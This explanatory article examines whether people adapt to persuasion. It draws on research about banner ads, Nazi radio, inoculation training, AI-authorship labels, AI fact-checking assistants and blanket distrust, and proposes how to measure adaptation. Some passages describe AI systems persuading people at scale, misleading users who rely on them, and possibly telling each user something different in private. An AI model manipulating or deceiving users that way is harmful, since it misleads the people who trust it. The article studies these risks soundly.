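Whole populations can learn to ignore a method of persuasion. About 44% of the people who saw one of the first banner adverts, on the website HotWired in 1994, reportedly clicked on it. Twenty years later, a typical click rate was around 0.1%. In an eye-tracking study published in 2003, Xavier Drèze and François-Xavier Hussherr found that people avoided looking at banners.

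Learning is probably not the only cause of this fall, since banners also spread to many more pages, often in worse positions. Clicks are also a poor measure of influence. When Randall Lewis and David Reiley tested online adverts for a large American retailer, about 78% of the extra sales came from people who had never clicked on them.

The effects of propaganda depend heavily on what people already think. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared German areas with better and worse radio reception. Before 1933, when radio favoured the Weimar government, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. This effect reversed after Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took over the broadcasts. Later, antisemitic programmes increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced it where antisemitism had historically been low.

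Schooling and youth groups had longer-lasting effects. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) used German surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that extreme antisemitism was two to three times as common among people who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. The increase was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so prior attitudes mattered here too. But these beliefs outlasted the regime by fifty years, which suggests that people can be influenced, at least when they are children and the state controls most of what they hear for up to twelve years.

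Mercier accepts that adults can also change their minds on important issues. Over the past 40 years, for example, many people in Western countries have become more favourable to gay marriage. He attributes such changes largely to years of conversation with friends, relatives and colleagues, and told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to imagine anyone having such conversations on a large scale. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of regular users has the necessary reach, though it may lack a friend's credibility.

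### Training people to resist

Inoculation is meant to speed up adaptation. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weak form of the threat, usually an example of a manipulative technique with an explanation of how it works. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and showed them as adverts on YouTube. In a test with 22,632 users, those who had seen a video within the past day were about five percentage points better at recognising the technique than those who had not seen one.

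The protection fades over time. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games seemed to disappear sooner. Reminders helped people remember what they had learned.

Some efforts to counter misinformation also make people doubt true claims. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that the games mainly made players more likely to call any headline false. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. But Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) combined 33 inoculation experiments and found no general shift towards disbelief, so the side effect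 seems avoidable.

Training that makes people more skeptical of all news can lead them to reject more true items than false ones, because most news is true. Mercier puts false news at 2% or 3% of what circulates on social networks. If 300 of 10,000 news items are false, and training makes people five percentage points less likely to believe each item, they will reject 15 more false items and 485 more true ones.

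### Whether people discount what an AI tells them

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do little to protect them from its arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, and others that a human expert had. Nearly all believed the label, but it had no significant effect on how much they changed their minds. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with 955 people who discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an AI. The conversations reduced belief by about the same amount whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

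Labels do affect how people judge headlines. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Sperber and colleagues' account suggests why headlines differ from arguments. People accept some claims because they trust the source and others because they find the argument sound, and a headline gives them no argument to assess.

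An AI's arguments consist largely of factual claims that listeners can't check on the spot, and the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed that people are poor at sensing which persuaders are making false claims. A label revealing who paid for the message might work better, since people naturally check motives. But Lin and colleagues told voters that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded them.

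### AI assistants as a defence

People could ask another AI to check what they hear. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from either one AI adviser or two arguing opposite sides. Accuracy was about 10% higher with two advisers. People who started with mainstream beliefs improved most, but sceptics improved as well.

Thomas Renault and colleagues studied about 1.7 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity in 2025. The chatbots agreed on just over half of the posts and strongly disagreed on roughly one in seven. The researchers also ran an experiment, in which the chatbots' verdicts changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks usually do. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok.

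An assistant can also mislead the people who rely on it. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that when an early version of ChatGPT wrongly labelled true headlines as false, people believed those headlines less. Later models make fewer of these mistakes, but people who rely on an assistant also give its owner influence over what they believe. Asking a second assistant helps only if the two are independent. If both learned the same error from the same sources, their agreement is not additional evidence that they are right.

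The main advantage of assistants is that they can adapt quickly. People took years to learn to ignore banner adverts, but a company can update an assistant for all its users within days. If persuasive AI keeps improving every few months, people are unlikely to adapt fast enough through habit alone, but they might with good assistants.

### Cheap signals and blanket distrust

Communication between rivals can work if signals are hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, and Mercier explains that the dogs can take this as a sign of fitness because a sick gazelle can't do it. Human listeners also rely on such signals. One is effort, which AI makes easy to fake, and another is reputation. A person who lies to friends risks losing them, but whoever runs an AI can replace an exposed account with a new one. A well-known assistant has a reputation to lose, but its conversations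 are private, so users may not discover that it has told each of them something different.

Mercier expects people to keep relying on sources they already trust, such as a good newspaper or a knowledgeable colleague, no matter how much rubbish they also encounter. This is plausible as long as those sources remain reliable, a condition he accepts.

People can also protect themselves by distrusting everything. Someone who thinks a speaker would make the same claim whether or not it was true learns nothing from hearing it. This distrust blocks good evidence as well as lies. People who refused to listen to any AI would be safe from AI propaganda, but they would also miss conversations like those that weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

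Widespread distrust can help a manipulator. Mercier notes that during the Second World War, when Germans no longer believed their own government's propaganda, the government tried to discredit the BBC instead. Making people doubt everyone is probably easier than winning their trust, and it may be enough for a ruler who only needs them to do nothing. So even if an AI can do little to convert people, it could still leave them much less well informed.

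### How to measure adaptation

Existing experiments on AI persuasion used different models, topics and participants, so comparing their results doesn't show whether people are becoming harder to persuade. Researchers could find out by keeping one model unchanged and testing it every year on new random samples, alongside the newest model and some human persuaders. If the old model's effect fell from 12 points to 8 over two years while the newest model's stayed at 12, people would be adapting about as fast as the models improved. If the human persuaders' effect also fell by a third, people would probably have become harder to persuade in general, not better at resisting AI.

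The tests should include both true and false claims and score them separately. Useful adaptation would lower belief in false claims while leaving belief in true ones about the same. If belief in both fell equally, people would just have become more distrustful. Running the tests with and without an assistant would show how much of the resistance came from the people themselves.

Outside the laboratory, researchers could track how many people lose money per million fraud attempts. Total losses can rise even while people get better at spotting scams, because AI makes each attempt cheaper. If the share of people who fall for a scam halves but the number of attempts grows tenfold, there will still be five times as many victims.
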